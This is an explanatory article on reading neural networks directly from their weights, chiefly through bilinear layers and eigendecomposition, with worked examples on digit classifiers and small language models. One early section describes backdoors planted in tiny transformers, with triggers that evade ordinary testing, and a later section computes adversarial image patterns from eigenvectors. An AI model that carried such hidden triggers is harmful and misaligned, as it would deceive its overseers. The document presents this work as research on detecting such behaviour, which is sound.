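# Neural network architectures designed so that their weights can be read directly

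## What does it mean to read a network from its weights, and what stands in the way?

A neural network is a long series of calculations that use a large set of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. The intermediate values the network computes, called activations, change with the input. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out how trained networks do what they do, and most of its methods start by running the network on many inputs and recording which activations rise and fall.

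A smaller line of work starts from the weights. It aims for an input-independent reading, which is a description of what a network computes, derived from the weights alone without any dataset. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) compares the task to reverse-engineering a large compiled program, with the weights as the assembly instructions. Because this is hard for ordinary networks, some researchers have changed the network itself, mostly by replacing its usual nonlinear functions with multiplication, so that they can decompose the weights algebraically.

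### The parts of a transformer

Most of the networks discussed here are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An embedding matrix turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. This vector is the initial state of the residual stream, the vector at each position that every layer reads from and adds to. An unembedding matrix turns the final state of the residual stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores give the model's prediction of the next token.

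The layers in between are of two kinds. An attention layer moves information between positions. For each position, it computes how much weight to give that position and each earlier one, then adds in a weighted mixture of their information. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a weight matrix, passes each number in the product through a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to write the result back. The numbers between the two matrices are the layer's neurons. MLP layers hold about two thirds of a language model's parameters, according to *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (Sharkey, 2023), so a method that cannot handle them misses most of the model.

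The simplest network to read from its weights is a transformer with no layers, and *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) begins with this case. The embedding matrix W_E turns the input token into a vector, and the unembedding matrix W_U turns that vector into scores for the next token. The product W_U W_E is therefore a table with one row and one column per vocabulary token, and each entry is the amount by which one token raises or lowers the score of another as its successor. For example, a reader could find that "Barack" raises the score of "Obama" by looking up the entry, without running the model.

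The residual stream is only a sum, so the output weights of one layer can be multiplied by the input weights of a later one. Elhage and colleagues call the products virtual weights, and they measure how strongly the later layer picks up what the earlier one wrote. If transformers consisted only of such matrices, one could read the whole model by multiplying them out.

Single neurons are often polysemantic, which means that one neuron takes part in several unrelated computations. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. Both camps use sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which researchers train on a model's activations to rewrite them as a few active features from a large dictionary. Ideally, these are features that a person can name, such as "text in French". The dictionary depends on the SAE's training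 data. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026), a paper on reading an image-and-text model without data, notes that SAEs trained on similar datasets can end up with entirely different dictionaries.

### Claims about the inputs tried and claims about every input

Suppose a researcher runs a model on ten thousand sentences and finds that some feature is active only on those about France. The finding probably carries over to similar sentences, but it may fail on a sentence in a language or format that the sample lacked. In contrast, an entry in the table W_U W_E holds for every input to the zero-layer model, because the table is the whole model. A claim read from weights is true of every input, provided the reading is exact.

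Safety work often needs claims that hold for every input. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) gives the examples that a model will never lie or never manipulate its users, and observes that machine learning normally deals with averages over a distribution of inputs. A model can do well on average and still fail terribly in rare cases.

The plainest exception is dormant behaviour, which a model's weights can produce but ordinary test inputs do not elicit. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) worked with tiny transformers that sort sequences of four tokens into ten classes. In some of them they planted a backdoor, a rule that makes the model output a class fixed in advance whenever a particular token, the trigger, is in the first position. Tests without the trigger in that position will not activate the rule. With a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens, a tester could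 try every one, but a three-token trigger from a vocabulary of 50,000 has 125 trillion candidates. Kabra and colleagues call activation-based methods reactive because they can show such behaviour only after someone supplies the right input.

Weights cover all inputs, including the enormous number that never occur, so a connection may look important in the matrix while playing no part in what the model does in practice. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), which combines weights with real data, notes that a weight matrix can be decomposed in many ways and that the weights alone do not determine which of the pieces the model uses on that data. *Circuit Insights* (2025) gives an example from a language model. The vocabulary tokens with the strongest weight connections to one feature were "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", which had nothing to do with the feature's behaviour. The feature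 became active through strong input from another feature upstream. That connection was also in the weights, but a reader who looked only at the vocabulary connections would have misunderstood the feature.

### Why a nonlinearity blocks the reading

The most common nonlinear function in textbook MLP layers is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Two neurons are enough to show how it makes the weights hard to read.

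Multiplying out a layer's weights, as with W_U W_E, can misrepresent what the layer computes if it has a nonlinearity. For example, a layer with inputs a and b might have two neurons that compute ReLU(a − b) and ReLU(b − a), and output their sum. This output is |a − b|, the distance between the inputs. But multiplying out the weights ignores the ReLUs. Input a reaches the output with weight +1 through the first neuron and −1 through the second, so its total weight is zero. The same is true of b, so the output would appear to depend on neither input.

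| Input (a, b) | First neuron | Second neuron | What the layer computes | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | on | off | a − b | 2 |
| (1, 3) | off | on | b − a | 2 |

Once we know which neuron is on, the layer is linear and easy to read. But raising a increases the output in the first row and decreases it in the second, because a different neuron is on in each. Which weights matter depends on which neurons the input switches on, and we can't tell that from the weight matrix without knowing the input.

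In real networks too, multiplying weights across layers while ignoring the nonlinearity can hide a neuron's influence. Voss and colleagues studied neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that detect boundaries between fine and coarse texture, whichever side the fine texture is on. When they multiplied weights across two layers this way, the fine-texture detectors appeared to have little influence on the boundary neurons. Those detectors both excite and inhibit the boundary neurons, depending on context, and the two effects had cancelled.

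Sharkey writes the output of a ReLU layer with weight matrix W and input vector x as m(x) ⊙ Wx, where ⊙ multiplies two vectors element by element and m(x) is a mask of ones and zeros that marks which neurons are on. For other nonlinear functions σ, the mask holds graded values, σ(Wx) divided by Wx for each neuron. In both cases, the only general way to find m(x) is to run x through the layer. The explanation is therefore circular, because one must know what the layer did with an input before one can know how the layer treats it.

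The weights determine the function completely, and for two neurons one can list the cases by hand, as in the table. But a layer of n neurons has up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns. For 1,024 neurons, a small layer by current standards, that is a 309-digit number. Many of the patterns can never occur, but the rest are still too many to list. The bilinear layer avoids this problem by making the mask itself a linear function of the input.

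### Softmax and normalisation

Attention has a similar problem. A fixed matrix, which can be read directly, determines a score for how well each pair of positions matches. The layer then applies a softmax, which takes the exponential of every score and divides by the total so that the attention weights sum to one. If an earlier token has score 2 and its only competitor has score 0, the earlier token gets 88% of the attention. Adding a third token with score 4 reduces that share to 12%, although neither the first token nor any weight in the model has changed. Elhage and colleagues dealt with this by splitting each attention head (one of the parallel units that make up an attention layer) into two circuits. The output-value circuit, which determines what a head copies, is a plain product of matrices. The query-key circuit produces the scores that determine where the head copies from, but its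 weights can be read only as far as those scores, before the softmax is applied.

Normalisation layers are the remaining obstacle. Before most layers, a standard transformer rescales the residual stream to a common size. If some component has added a large vector in an unrelated direction, the rescaling shrinks everything else, so the strength of any one connection depends on all the other contents of the stream. Elhage and colleagues left normalisation out of their analysis, arguing that one can fold it into the neighbouring weights "up to a variable scaling". That is reasonable for finding out what a head does, but less so for a claim about every input, since the scaling varies with the input. They also left out MLP layers, which they said they had had much less success in understanding.

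### Exact, interpretable and complete

"We can read this network" may mean several things, and it is worth fixing three of them.

A reading is exact if it reproduces the output of the layer it describes for every input, interpretable if a person can understand it, and complete if it leaves nothing out. A reading can have one of these properties without the others. The attention-only analysis by Elhage and colleagues describes some small models faithfully, but it omits the MLP layers of a normal transformer, so it is far from a complete account of one. A feature label from an SAE may be interpretable without being exact.

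An exact description of a network can be too large to interpret, as Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) show in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. They trained a single-layer transformer without normalisation, so that every path through it is a fixed product of matrices apart from the attention pattern and the MLP neurons. They replaced the MLP layer with a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that approximates the layer using sparse features, and wrote out all the virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and output scores. The result reproduces the original model exactly, apart from the transcoder's error, but it expands 2.9 million parameters to about 331 million, too many for anyone to survey.

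Many of those weights are also misleading. The largest direct connection from the token "IN" to the output favours the continuation "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training set. Turner and colleagues call such connections interference weights. They arise because thousands of features share a residual stream of only 256 dimensions, so some pairs get connected as a side effect, and these connections are useless or harmful. Size alone did not distinguish interference weights from important ones, because both could be large.

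Discarding the junk is the obvious remedy, but it makes the reading less complete. Turner and colleagues ranked the virtual weights by their average effect on the model's predictions, estimated over about 537 million tokens of training text. Removing the 70% with the least effect raised the loss, the measure of prediction error, by only about 0.01, compared with a training loss of about 3.3. That increase is well worth accepting when describing ordinary behaviour, but average effect is the wrong test for dormant behaviour. A connection that matters only when a rare trigger appears has almost no average effect on ordinary text, so it would be among the first removed. Any reading that drops small terms could miss dormant behaviour in this way unless someone can bound what the dropped terms could do on the worst input.

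Even in networks that are easier to analyze, an exact description is not enough for understanding. In *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) decompose a bilinear layer into parts that together equal the original computation, but they caution that each part is not guaranteed to have a single meaning.

### From weights to activations and back

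Researchers were interested in weights before the bilinear designs. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, proposed that a network's features, connected by weights, form circuits that people can study and understand. The work on InceptionV1 and on small attention-only transformers followed in the next year. Activation-based methods then became dominant, and SAEs became the favourite tool for transformers. According to *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026), the predominant way to interpret an SAE feature was still to collect texts that activate it and ask a language model to explain what they share. Interference was part of the reason for the shift. Turner and colleagues write that researchers originally turned to graphs of what influences what on a single prompt to avoid interference weights.

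Pearce and colleagues object that SAEs and related methods show which features are present but not how the network forms them or what they do downstream. In 2023, Sharkey proposed returning to the weights and replacing the layer that made them unreadable with a bilinear layer, which already existed and performed well in small language models. Few people have taken this up so far. In *Tensor Methods for Language Models*, Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues (2026) counted only "a handful of very recent works" that focus on interpreting this kind of multiplicative structure.

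## How does a bilinear layer make its computation visible in its weights?

The bilinear layer is a simplified form of the gated linear unit (GLU), a type of MLP layer found in many current language models. A GLU multiplies its input vector x by two weight matrices, W and V. It passes the second product through a nonlinear function σ, multiplies the two results element by element, and applies a third matrix, P, to produce the output:

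GLU(x) = P((Wx) ⊙ σ(Vx))

The side with σ works as a gate. Where an entry of σ(Vx) is close to zero, it blocks the matching entry of Wx, and where it is large, it lets that entry through. A bilinear layer leaves out σ:

Bilinear(x) = P((Wx) ⊙ (Vx))

Each side is now a matrix product, but the layer is still nonlinear because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on x. It can therefore compute functions that no single matrix can.

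The bilinear layer predates its use in interpretability. Sharkey traces it to work on language modelling by Mnih and Hinton in 2007 and by Dauphin and colleagues in 2016. In a theoretical note in 2023, he argued that linear algebra could describe such a layer completely, but left it to later experiments to test whether the description would be understandable. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg reported the first experiments in a 2024 workshop paper, *Weight-based Decomposition*, which introduced the eigendecomposition explained below. They then extended the work with Oramas and Sharkey in a longer paper, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR (Pearce et al., 2025).

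### From two weight matrices to a table of pairs

Consider one hidden neuron, with row w in the matrix W and row v in the matrix V. Its value is (w·x)(v·x), where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. With two inputs, this expands to

(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)(v₁x₁ + v₂x₂) = w₁v₁x₁² + w₁v₂x₁x₂ + w₂v₁x₂x₁ + w₂v₂x₂²

Every term is a product of two inputs, multiplied by a number that depends only on the weights. Those numbers form a matrix, wvᵀ, whose entry in row i and column j is wᵢvⱼ. The neuron's value is xᵀ(wvᵀ)x. Pearce and colleagues call wvᵀ an interaction matrix, because each entry gives how strongly one pair of inputs contributes to the neuron. No entry depends on which other neurons are on, so a bilinear layer avoids the obstacle that a ReLU creates.

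Sharkey compares layers by how far their computation can be broken into separate contributions. A linear layer's output is a sum of contributions from individual input features, and a bilinear layer's output is a sum of contributions from pairs of features. In a ReLU layer, the contribution of one feature can depend on all the others at once. For example, if three inputs can each be 0 or 1, the neuron ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) outputs 1 only when all three are 1. The effect of x₁ depends on x₂ and x₃ together, so a sum over pairs cannot describe it, and a single bilinear layer cannot compute a three-way AND.

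A layer has one interaction matrix for each neuron. Stacking these matrices gives a third-order tensor, an array with three indices instead of a matrix's two. This is the bilinear tensor B, with entries

bₐᵢⱼ = wₐᵢvₐⱼ

where a numbers the neurons and i and j number the inputs. Single neurons are rarely the right thing to study, however, because P mixes them before they reach the residual stream. A reader usually wants to know what moves the layer's output in some chosen direction u, such as the unembedding vector of a particular token. If pₐ is the column of P that belongs to neuron a, the interaction matrix for direction u is the weighted sum

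Q = Σₐ (u·pₐ) wₐvₐᵀ

and the layer's output along u is exactly xᵀQx. The direction can also be a contrast. To find out what makes a model prefer one answer to another, a reader can subtract one answer's interaction matrix from the other's, as Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) explain in *Bilinear Decomposition*, a plain-language summary of the method.

Working one direction at a time also leaves far fewer numbers to examine. One of the language models that Pearce and colleagues studied has 512 numbers in its residual stream and 2,048 neurons in each MLP layer. The three weight matrices of one layer contain about 3.1 million numbers in total, and the full tensor, with P multiplied in, has 512³ entries, or about 134 million. The interaction matrix for a single direction has 262,144 entries.

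Breaking the output into pairs also helps connect the MLP with attention. In a one-layer transformer, the vector that enters the MLP is the current token's embedding plus whatever the attention heads have brought in from earlier positions. A bilinear layer multiplies two copies of this sum, so its output splits into four groups of terms. Both factors come from the current token in one group and through attention in another, and the remaining two groups have one of each. Sharkey wrote out all four, extending the earlier analysis of attention-only transformers to a model with an MLP layer. The weights in every term are fixed, but the attention patterns still come from a softmax, so they depend on the input.

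### Why only the symmetric part matters

The terms w₁v₂x₁x₂ and w₂v₁x₂x₁ in the expansion above contain the same product of inputs, so only the sum of their coefficients affects the output. Replacing both coefficients with their average therefore leaves the output unchanged and turns Q into the symmetric matrix (Q + Qᵀ)/2.

The part this discards, S = (Q − Qᵀ)/2, contributes nothing for any input. *CP-MLPs* (Arefin, Heidari et al., 2026) gives a short proof. Because Sᵀ = −S, transposing xᵀSx reverses its sign. But xᵀSx is a single number, so transposing it also leaves it unchanged, which means it must be zero.

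Symmetrising the interaction matrix removes differences in the weights that don't affect the function. For example, a network can compute x₁x₂ with one neuron that multiplies x₁ by x₂. It can also square (x₁ + x₂)/2 with one neuron and (x₁ − x₂)/2 with another, then subtract the second result from the first. The weight matrices differ, so a reader who went through them neuron by neuron might describe two different mechanisms, but the symmetric interaction matrix is the same.

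In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) use a classical result called polarisation, which matches each polynomial of a given degree with exactly one symmetric tensor. Any two bilinear layers therefore compute the same function if and only if their symmetric tensors are equal. This means the symmetric tensor describes the function itself, regardless of how training spread it over the neurons.

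### Three analyses and what each one needs

An exact table of 262,144 entries is still too large to understand by looking at it. Pearce and colleagues offer three ways to simplify it, and the choice depends on what the reader already knows about the layer's inputs and outputs.

| What the reader supplies | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful input and output directions | Rewrite the tensor in terms of those features | A weight for each pair of input features and each output feature |
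| One meaningful output direction | Eigendecomposition of its interaction matrix | Input directions, ranked by eigenvalue |
| Nothing beyond the weights | Higher-order singular value decomposition | Output directions, ranked by singular value, each with an interaction matrix |

A reader who has features for both the layer's inputs and its outputs can use them in place of the raw coordinates. For input features with directions f and g, and an output feature whose interaction matrix is Q, the interaction weight is fᵀQg. The features usually come from two SAEs, one trained on the layer's inputs and one on its outputs. The input directions are the first SAE's decoder directions, and the output directions are the second SAE's encoder directions.

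In the model described above, Pearce and colleagues used SAEs with 2,048 features, of which 30 are active at a time. That gives about 2.1 million possible pairs for each output feature, counting each feature's pairing with itself, but only 465 can contribute on any one token. The weight of each pair is an exact property of the layer, but the sum over all pairs reproduces the layer's output only as well as the SAE reproduces its input.

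Eigendecomposition needs only an output direction. An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix stretches or reverses without turning, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which it does so. A symmetric matrix with d rows always has d eigenvectors at right angles to one another, with real eigenvalues, and one can rebuild the matrix from them. If the eigenvectors eᵢ have length one and their eigenvalues are λᵢ, then

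Q = Σᵢ λᵢ eᵢeᵢᵀ

and so the output along u is

xᵀQx = Σᵢ λᵢ(eᵢ·x)²

The decomposition has no cross terms. In the 512-dimensional model, the symmetric matrix describes 131,328 distinct pairs of inputs, and the decomposition replaces them with at most 512 terms. Each term measures how far the input lies along one direction, squares the result and multiplies it by a constant. Q is half the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the output, and *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (Belrose et al., 2025) describes the method in those terms.

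The eigenvalues also rank the terms. For any given number of terms, keeping those whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value gives the closest possible approximation to the entries of Q. If a few eigenvalues are much larger than the rest, as Pearce and colleagues often found in trained models, a reader can concentrate on a few directions. But this may not be the best approximation to the model's behaviour on real inputs, because those inputs may hardly vary along a direction with a large eigenvalue.

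The third analysis is the only one of the three that needs no features or directions chosen in advance. It flattens each output's interaction matrix into a row and stacks the rows into a single matrix. An ordinary singular value decomposition (SVD) then writes this matrix as a sum of terms, each consisting of an output direction, a pattern of input pairs and a singular value that measures the term's size. Folding a pattern back into a square gives an interaction matrix, which the reader can decompose into eigenvectors as before. The ordinary SVD uses only the weights, and so can eigendecomposition if its output direction comes from the weights, as an unembedding vector does. Sharkey had suggested a higher-order SVD in 2023, along with looking at the largest entries of B. A drawback of starting without chosen directions is that those the analysis finds may not mean anything to a person. In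 a classifier of handwritten digits, Pearce and colleagues found that the leading directions corresponded roughly to recognisable contrasts, such as vertical against horizontal strokes, while the lesser ones were harder to describe.

### A worked example

Suppose x₁ measures how strongly an input contains a negation, such as "not", and x₂ measures how strongly it contains negative sentiment, such as "bad". If a layer should respond only when both are present, it can output the product x₁x₂. Pearce and colleagues found a circuit roughly like this in a small language model trained on children's stories.

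One neuron is enough, with w = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1). The matrix wvᵀ has a single nonzero entry, a 1 in the first row and second column. Symmetrising shares it between the two off-diagonal places:

| Q | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0 | ½ |
| x₂ | ½ | 0 |

In this form, the zeros on the diagonal mean that neither input has any effect by itself, and the two off-diagonal entries of 1/2 add up to a weight of 1 on the product of the inputs.

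To find the eigenvectors, multiply Q by (1, 1). The result is (½, ½), the same direction at half the length, so (1, 1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue +½. Multiplying Q by (1, −1) gives (−½, ½), which is −½ times the original, so (1, −1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue −½. Dividing each by √2 gives it length one:

e₁ = (1, 1)/√2, with λ₁ = +½
e₂ = (1, −1)/√2, with λ₂ = −½

For the input (1, 1), with both negation and sentiment present, e₁·x is 2/√2. Its square is 2, half of which is 1. The other eigenvector contributes nothing because e₂·x is 0, so the output is 1. For the input (1, 0), with negation alone, e₁·x and e₂·x are both 1/√2, and their squares are ½. The contributions are +¼ and −¼, which cancel, so the output is 0. The table lists other inputs.

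| x₁ (negation) | x₂ (sentiment) | Contribution of e₁ | Contribution of e₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | ¼ | −¼ | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | ¼ | −¼ | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The fourth row is reasonable behaviour for a sentiment circuit. If a negative x₂ stands for positive sentiment, then "not" followed by "good" pushes the output the opposite way from "not" followed by "bad". The last row is less desirable, because the layer responds to two negative values just as it does to two positive ones. This follows directly from the formula, but a test using only zeros and ones would miss it and show a perfect AND gate. It matters only if the model produces such inputs. SAE features, for example, are normally zero or positive.

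One eigenvector is the sum of the negation and sentiment directions and the other is their difference, so neither represents a single feature. The layer computes AND because the two eigenvectors' terms cancel when only one input is present. A reader who looked only at e₁ would wrongly conclude that the layer responds to either input alone. In this example, the interaction matrix is easier to understand when written in terms of known features than when decomposed into eigenvectors.

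The pair of opposite eigenvalues is no accident. As Arefin and colleagues point out, one can always write a product of two dot products as a difference of two squares:

(w·x)(v·x) = ¼((w + v)·x)² − ¼((w − v)·x)²

A neuron that multiplies two different directions therefore adds one positive and one negative term. If w and v are at right angles, as in the example, the two eigenvalues are equal in size. If the directions overlap, one eigenvalue is larger in size than the other. If they are the same, the smaller eigenvalue is zero and the neuron computes a square.

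Arefin and colleagues use this identity to work out how many neurons an interaction requires. The minimum is the number of positive eigenvalues or the number of negative ones, whichever is larger. For example, a matrix with three positive and five negative eigenvalues needs at least five neurons. They checked the rule by training small layers to reproduce six such matrices on eight inputs. With one neuron fewer than predicted, the layers learned almost nothing useful about the target, but with the predicted number, the error fell to the limit of the computer's precision. The eigenvalues therefore measure how complicated a computation is, even if the network spreads it over more neurons than it needs.

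### Sign, scale and biases

Each eigenvector enters the output through a square, so replacing eᵢ with −eᵢ does not change the result, and the sign that software returns for an eigenvector is arbitrary. For the same reason, an input that points along eᵢ activates that eigenvector's term as strongly as one that points the opposite way. The sign of the eigenvalue determines whether the term raises or lowers the output, and the eigenvector determines which inputs activate it.

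Pearce and colleagues compare this behaviour to an XOR gate, which responds to either of two things but not to both. The second eigenvector of the example gives the quantity (x₁ − x₂)². When each input is either 0 or 1, this quantity is 1 if exactly one input is present and 0 if both or neither are. Similarly, if an eigenvector of an image model has positive and negative regions, an image that matches either region alone will activate it, but if an image matches both, their contributions will largely cancel.

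Multiplying the whole input by a number a multiplies every dot product by a and every squared term by a². The output becomes a²xᵀQx, and each eigenvector contributes the same share of it as before. In the example, the input (2, 2) gives an output of 4, all of it still from e₁. This partly solves the problem of normalisation. Rescaling the residual stream before a bilinear layer changes the strength of the layer's output, which still depends on everything else in the stream, but it doesn't change the output's sign or which weights are responsible for it.

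These rules hold only for layers without biases, which are constants that many layers add to their matrix products. Without them, a bilinear layer has two restrictions. Its output is always zero when the input is zero, and it cannot pass a single input through unchanged, because every term is a product of two inputs. Biases b and c remove both restrictions:

(Wx + b) ⊙ (Vx + c) = Wx ⊙ Vx + c ⊙ Wx + b ⊙ Vx + b ⊙ c

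The first term on the right is the interaction part, as before. The next two are linear in x, and the last is constant. A bias here creates a direct linear path from input to output, whereas in an ordinary MLP layer it only shifts the point at which a neuron turns on.

A NOR gate, which outputs 1 only when both inputs are 0, needs all three parts. A single neuron can compute it as (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂), which expands to 1 − x₁ − x₂ + x₁x₂. To read such a layer, one adds an extra input that always equals 1 and treats the biases as its weights. The interaction matrix gains one row and one column:

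| Q | 1 | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −½ | −½ |
| x₁ | −½ | 0 | ½ |
| x₂ | −½ | ½ | 0 |

The top-left corner holds the constant, the rest of the first row and column holds the linear terms, and the remaining block is the interaction matrix of the AND gate. All the earlier algebra applies to this larger matrix, and Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues use the same construction in their result about equal functions. But the scaling rule no longer holds. Doubling x₁ and x₂ quadruples the interaction terms, doubles the linear terms and leaves the constant unchanged. Normalisation before a layer with biases can therefore change the relative sizes of the terms, and even the sign of the output.

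A bilinear layer with biases can represent every two-input logic gate, but Pearce and colleagues found that trained models often did not use this ability and learned quadratic substitutes for the constants instead. They trained most of their models without biases and report no loss of performance, although biases helped on one toy task that required a learned threshold.

### What the eigenvectors can get wrong

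The eigendecomposition is exact, but the requirement that eigenvectors stand at right angles can make the individual ones misleading.

Suppose that a layer detects two features whose directions f₁ and f₂ are 60 degrees apart, and outputs (f₁·x)² + (f₂·x)². Overlapping features like these are expected under superposition. The decomposition returns the direction halfway between them, with eigenvalue 1.5, and the direction of their difference, with eigenvalue 0.5. It cannot return f₁ and f₂ themselves because its eigenvectors must be at right angles. A reader who kept only the larger term would conclude that the layer detects one blurred feature. Keeping both terms preserves the function but still does not reveal the two original features. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg warn that a feature may be split among several eigenvectors, and that some eigenvectors may make sense only in combination with others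 that are active at the same time.

When two eigenvalues are equal, their eigenvectors are not unique. If f₁ and f₂ had been at right angles, both eigenvalues would have been 1, and any two perpendicular directions in the same plane would have been valid eigenvectors. The layer would then determine the plane but not the particular directions within it. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026), which uses a related design to decompose a language model's activations into quadratic features, similarly reports that the input subspace it recovers is stable even though the individual components are not. A claim about the space that a group of eigenvectors spans may therefore be safer than a claim about any one of them.

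A single eigenvector can also have several meanings, because its activation is squared and its positive and negative directions can stand for different things. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg saw this in a digit classifier, where the two directions of one eigenvector resembled a 1 written at different slants. They expect the problem to be worse in language models, where any one input contains only a few of the possible features. They give the example of images in which each digit occupies only one quarter of the picture. A model trained on those images could combine four unrelated features, one for each quarter, in a single eigenvector. The features would never appear together, so training would not penalize the model for combining them. The interaction matrix would not show that the features were separate, because that is a fact about the data.

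The choice of output direction can also depend on data. In a shallow classifier, the unembedding matrix supplies one direction for each class. The middle layers of a language model have no such list, so Pearce and colleagues use SAE features, which depend on the texts used to train the SAE. The decomposition of a chosen direction is still exact for every input, but if the SAE has no feature for some rare behaviour, researchers may not know to decompose the direction that produces it. The decompositions for different outputs also overlap, because eigenvectors are at right angles only within a single interaction matrix. An input chosen to activate one output's leading eigenvector may also activate those of several others.

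Pearce and colleagues propose applying sparse dictionary learning, the technique behind SAEs, to the bilinear tensor so that the directions don't have to be at right angles. The method would search for a small set of overlapping directions that together account for the weights.

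## What has been read from the weights of trained bilinear models?

The eigendecomposition is easiest to try on image classifiers, because researchers can turn each eigenvector back into a picture. Pearce and colleagues trained small networks on two standard datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing). Each network had an embedding matrix that turned the pixels into a vector, one bilinear layer, and an unembedding matrix that turned the layer's output into a score for each of ten classes. They then studied language models, where the readings are harder to make and depend more on data.

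### Strokes and edges

For each class, Pearce and colleagues took the unembedding vector as the output direction and decomposed its interaction matrix into eigenvectors. They then projected the eigenvectors back through the embedding matrix to get pictures, using only the weights and no input images. For the digits, the eigenvector with the largest positive eigenvalue usually showed a stroke typical of the digit or a rough picture of the whole digit. For clothing, the leading eigenvectors were edge detectors, such as one for the gap between trouser legs. These detectors rely on the squaring described earlier.

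Each digit had 512 eigenvalues, but only a small fraction were large enough to matter. For the digit 5, the first two positive eigenvectors detected the horizontal top stroke at different positions, and the next two detected the bottom of the digit. The negative eigenvectors were harder to describe but mostly detected features that count against a 5, such as an upward curve in the top right, where a 5 has its horizontal stroke.

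Looking at one eigenvector at a time can be misleading. In their earlier workshop paper, Pearce and colleagues found that the three images that most strongly activated the top positive eigenvector for the digit 1 were all 4s. They expected the top negative eigenvector to cancel this mistake because it responds to horizontal lines in the middle of the image, which 4s have but 1s don't. In the later paper, they traced how the network correctly classified a badly drawn 5. The positive eigenvectors supported 5, 6 and 8 about equally, and the network output 5 because the negative eigenvectors for 5 were the least active.

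To check whether the eigenvectors were accidents of a single training run, Pearce and colleagues trained five digit-recognition networks of each size from different random starting points. They compared the leading eigenvectors using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The average similarity for the top eigenvector was between 0.8 and 0.9, and tended to be higher in larger networks. Similarity was lower between networks of very different sizes. In the workshop paper, the leading eigenvectors of a network with 30 dimensions had similarities of 0.5 to 0.6 with their best matches in one with 300, although they still looked alike when displayed as pictures.

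They also deleted the smaller eigenvectors and measured accuracy again. In the workshop paper, keeping ten per digit lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The later paper reports that keeping a handful lowered it by about 0.01%. This is good evidence that the leading eigenvectors account for what the network does on ordinary digits, though not necessarily on unusual ones.

### Overfitting that shows in the weights

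Pictures of the eigenvectors can reveal overfitting before anyone tests the network on new images. An overfitted network has learned accidents of its training set instead of patterns that hold more widely. In networks trained without any precaution against overfitting, the top eigenvectors put large weights on scattered pixels near the edge of the image, where digits rarely have ink. The networks probably learned to treat these pixels as informative from a few odd training images.

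Adding random noise to the training images removed these stray weights. When every pixel is noisy, the network can't rely on single pixels that carry information in only a few images, so it has to use larger shapes. In the workshop paper, Pearce and colleagues added noise before every layer, which also raised accuracy on held-out images from 98.05% to 98.34%. Shifting, rotating or blurring the training images smeared the overfitted patches without removing them, and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, had little effect.

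The later paper gives conflicting results on whether noise also reduces the number of important eigenvectors. Its main text reports that more noise produces a spectrum with fewer large eigenvalues, but measurements in an appendix show noise increasing the number of important eigenvectors and weight decay, a penalty on large weights, reducing it. Both the main text and the appendix report that noise makes the individual pictures cleaner. A network's readability therefore depends on how it is trained as well as on its architecture.

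### A hidden rule and altered images

Pictures of strokes are easy to believe, so a case with a known answer is useful. In 2023, the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper published a challenge for interpretability researchers. He trained a network to label MNIST images "true" or "false" by a hidden rule, and asked others to find the rule by examining the network. An image was "true" if it closely resembled one particular picture of a 1, or that picture's negative, with light and dark swapped. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn found the rule that year by combining several methods, with access to the dataset and a hint about what to look for.

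The eigendecomposition does not work on Casper's original network, so Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on the same task. They subtracted the interaction matrix for "false" from the one for "true" and decomposed the result. One eigenvalue was large and positive, and the others were close to zero. The leading eigenvector looked like the target picture and was enough by itself to do the task. Its activation is squared, so it responds to both the target and its negative. Two eigenvectors with smaller eigenvalues seemed to fit chance features of the training set, and they disappeared with more regularisation, which is used to limit overfitting. The network also needed biases to learn how closely a picture had to resemble the target to count as "true".

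This is a success for reading from weights, since the calculation used neither images nor a hint. However, the task suited the method unusually well, because the rule "similar to this picture or to its negative" is almost exactly the squared dot product that a single eigenvector computes. Pearce and colleagues also knew the answer beforehand, and they did not recover the rule from the network Casper asked about.

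In their other test, Pearce and colleagues checked whether the eigenvectors affect the output as the weights imply. Without training anything or running the network, they used the eigenvectors for a chosen digit to calculate a fixed pattern that, when added to an image, should make the network mistake it for that digit. Adding this pattern reduced accuracy much more than adding the same pattern with its pixels shuffled, and it shifted the network's mistakes towards the chosen digit. Since shuffling changes the pattern's arrangement but not the amount of disturbance, the result is hard to explain unless the network uses the directions found in the weights.

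Even when confined to the outer edge of the image, where pixels are active in less than 1% of examples, the pattern caused misclassifications in a network trained without noise. Ordinary test images would rarely use the weights for those pixels, but the weights were visible in the eigenvectors.

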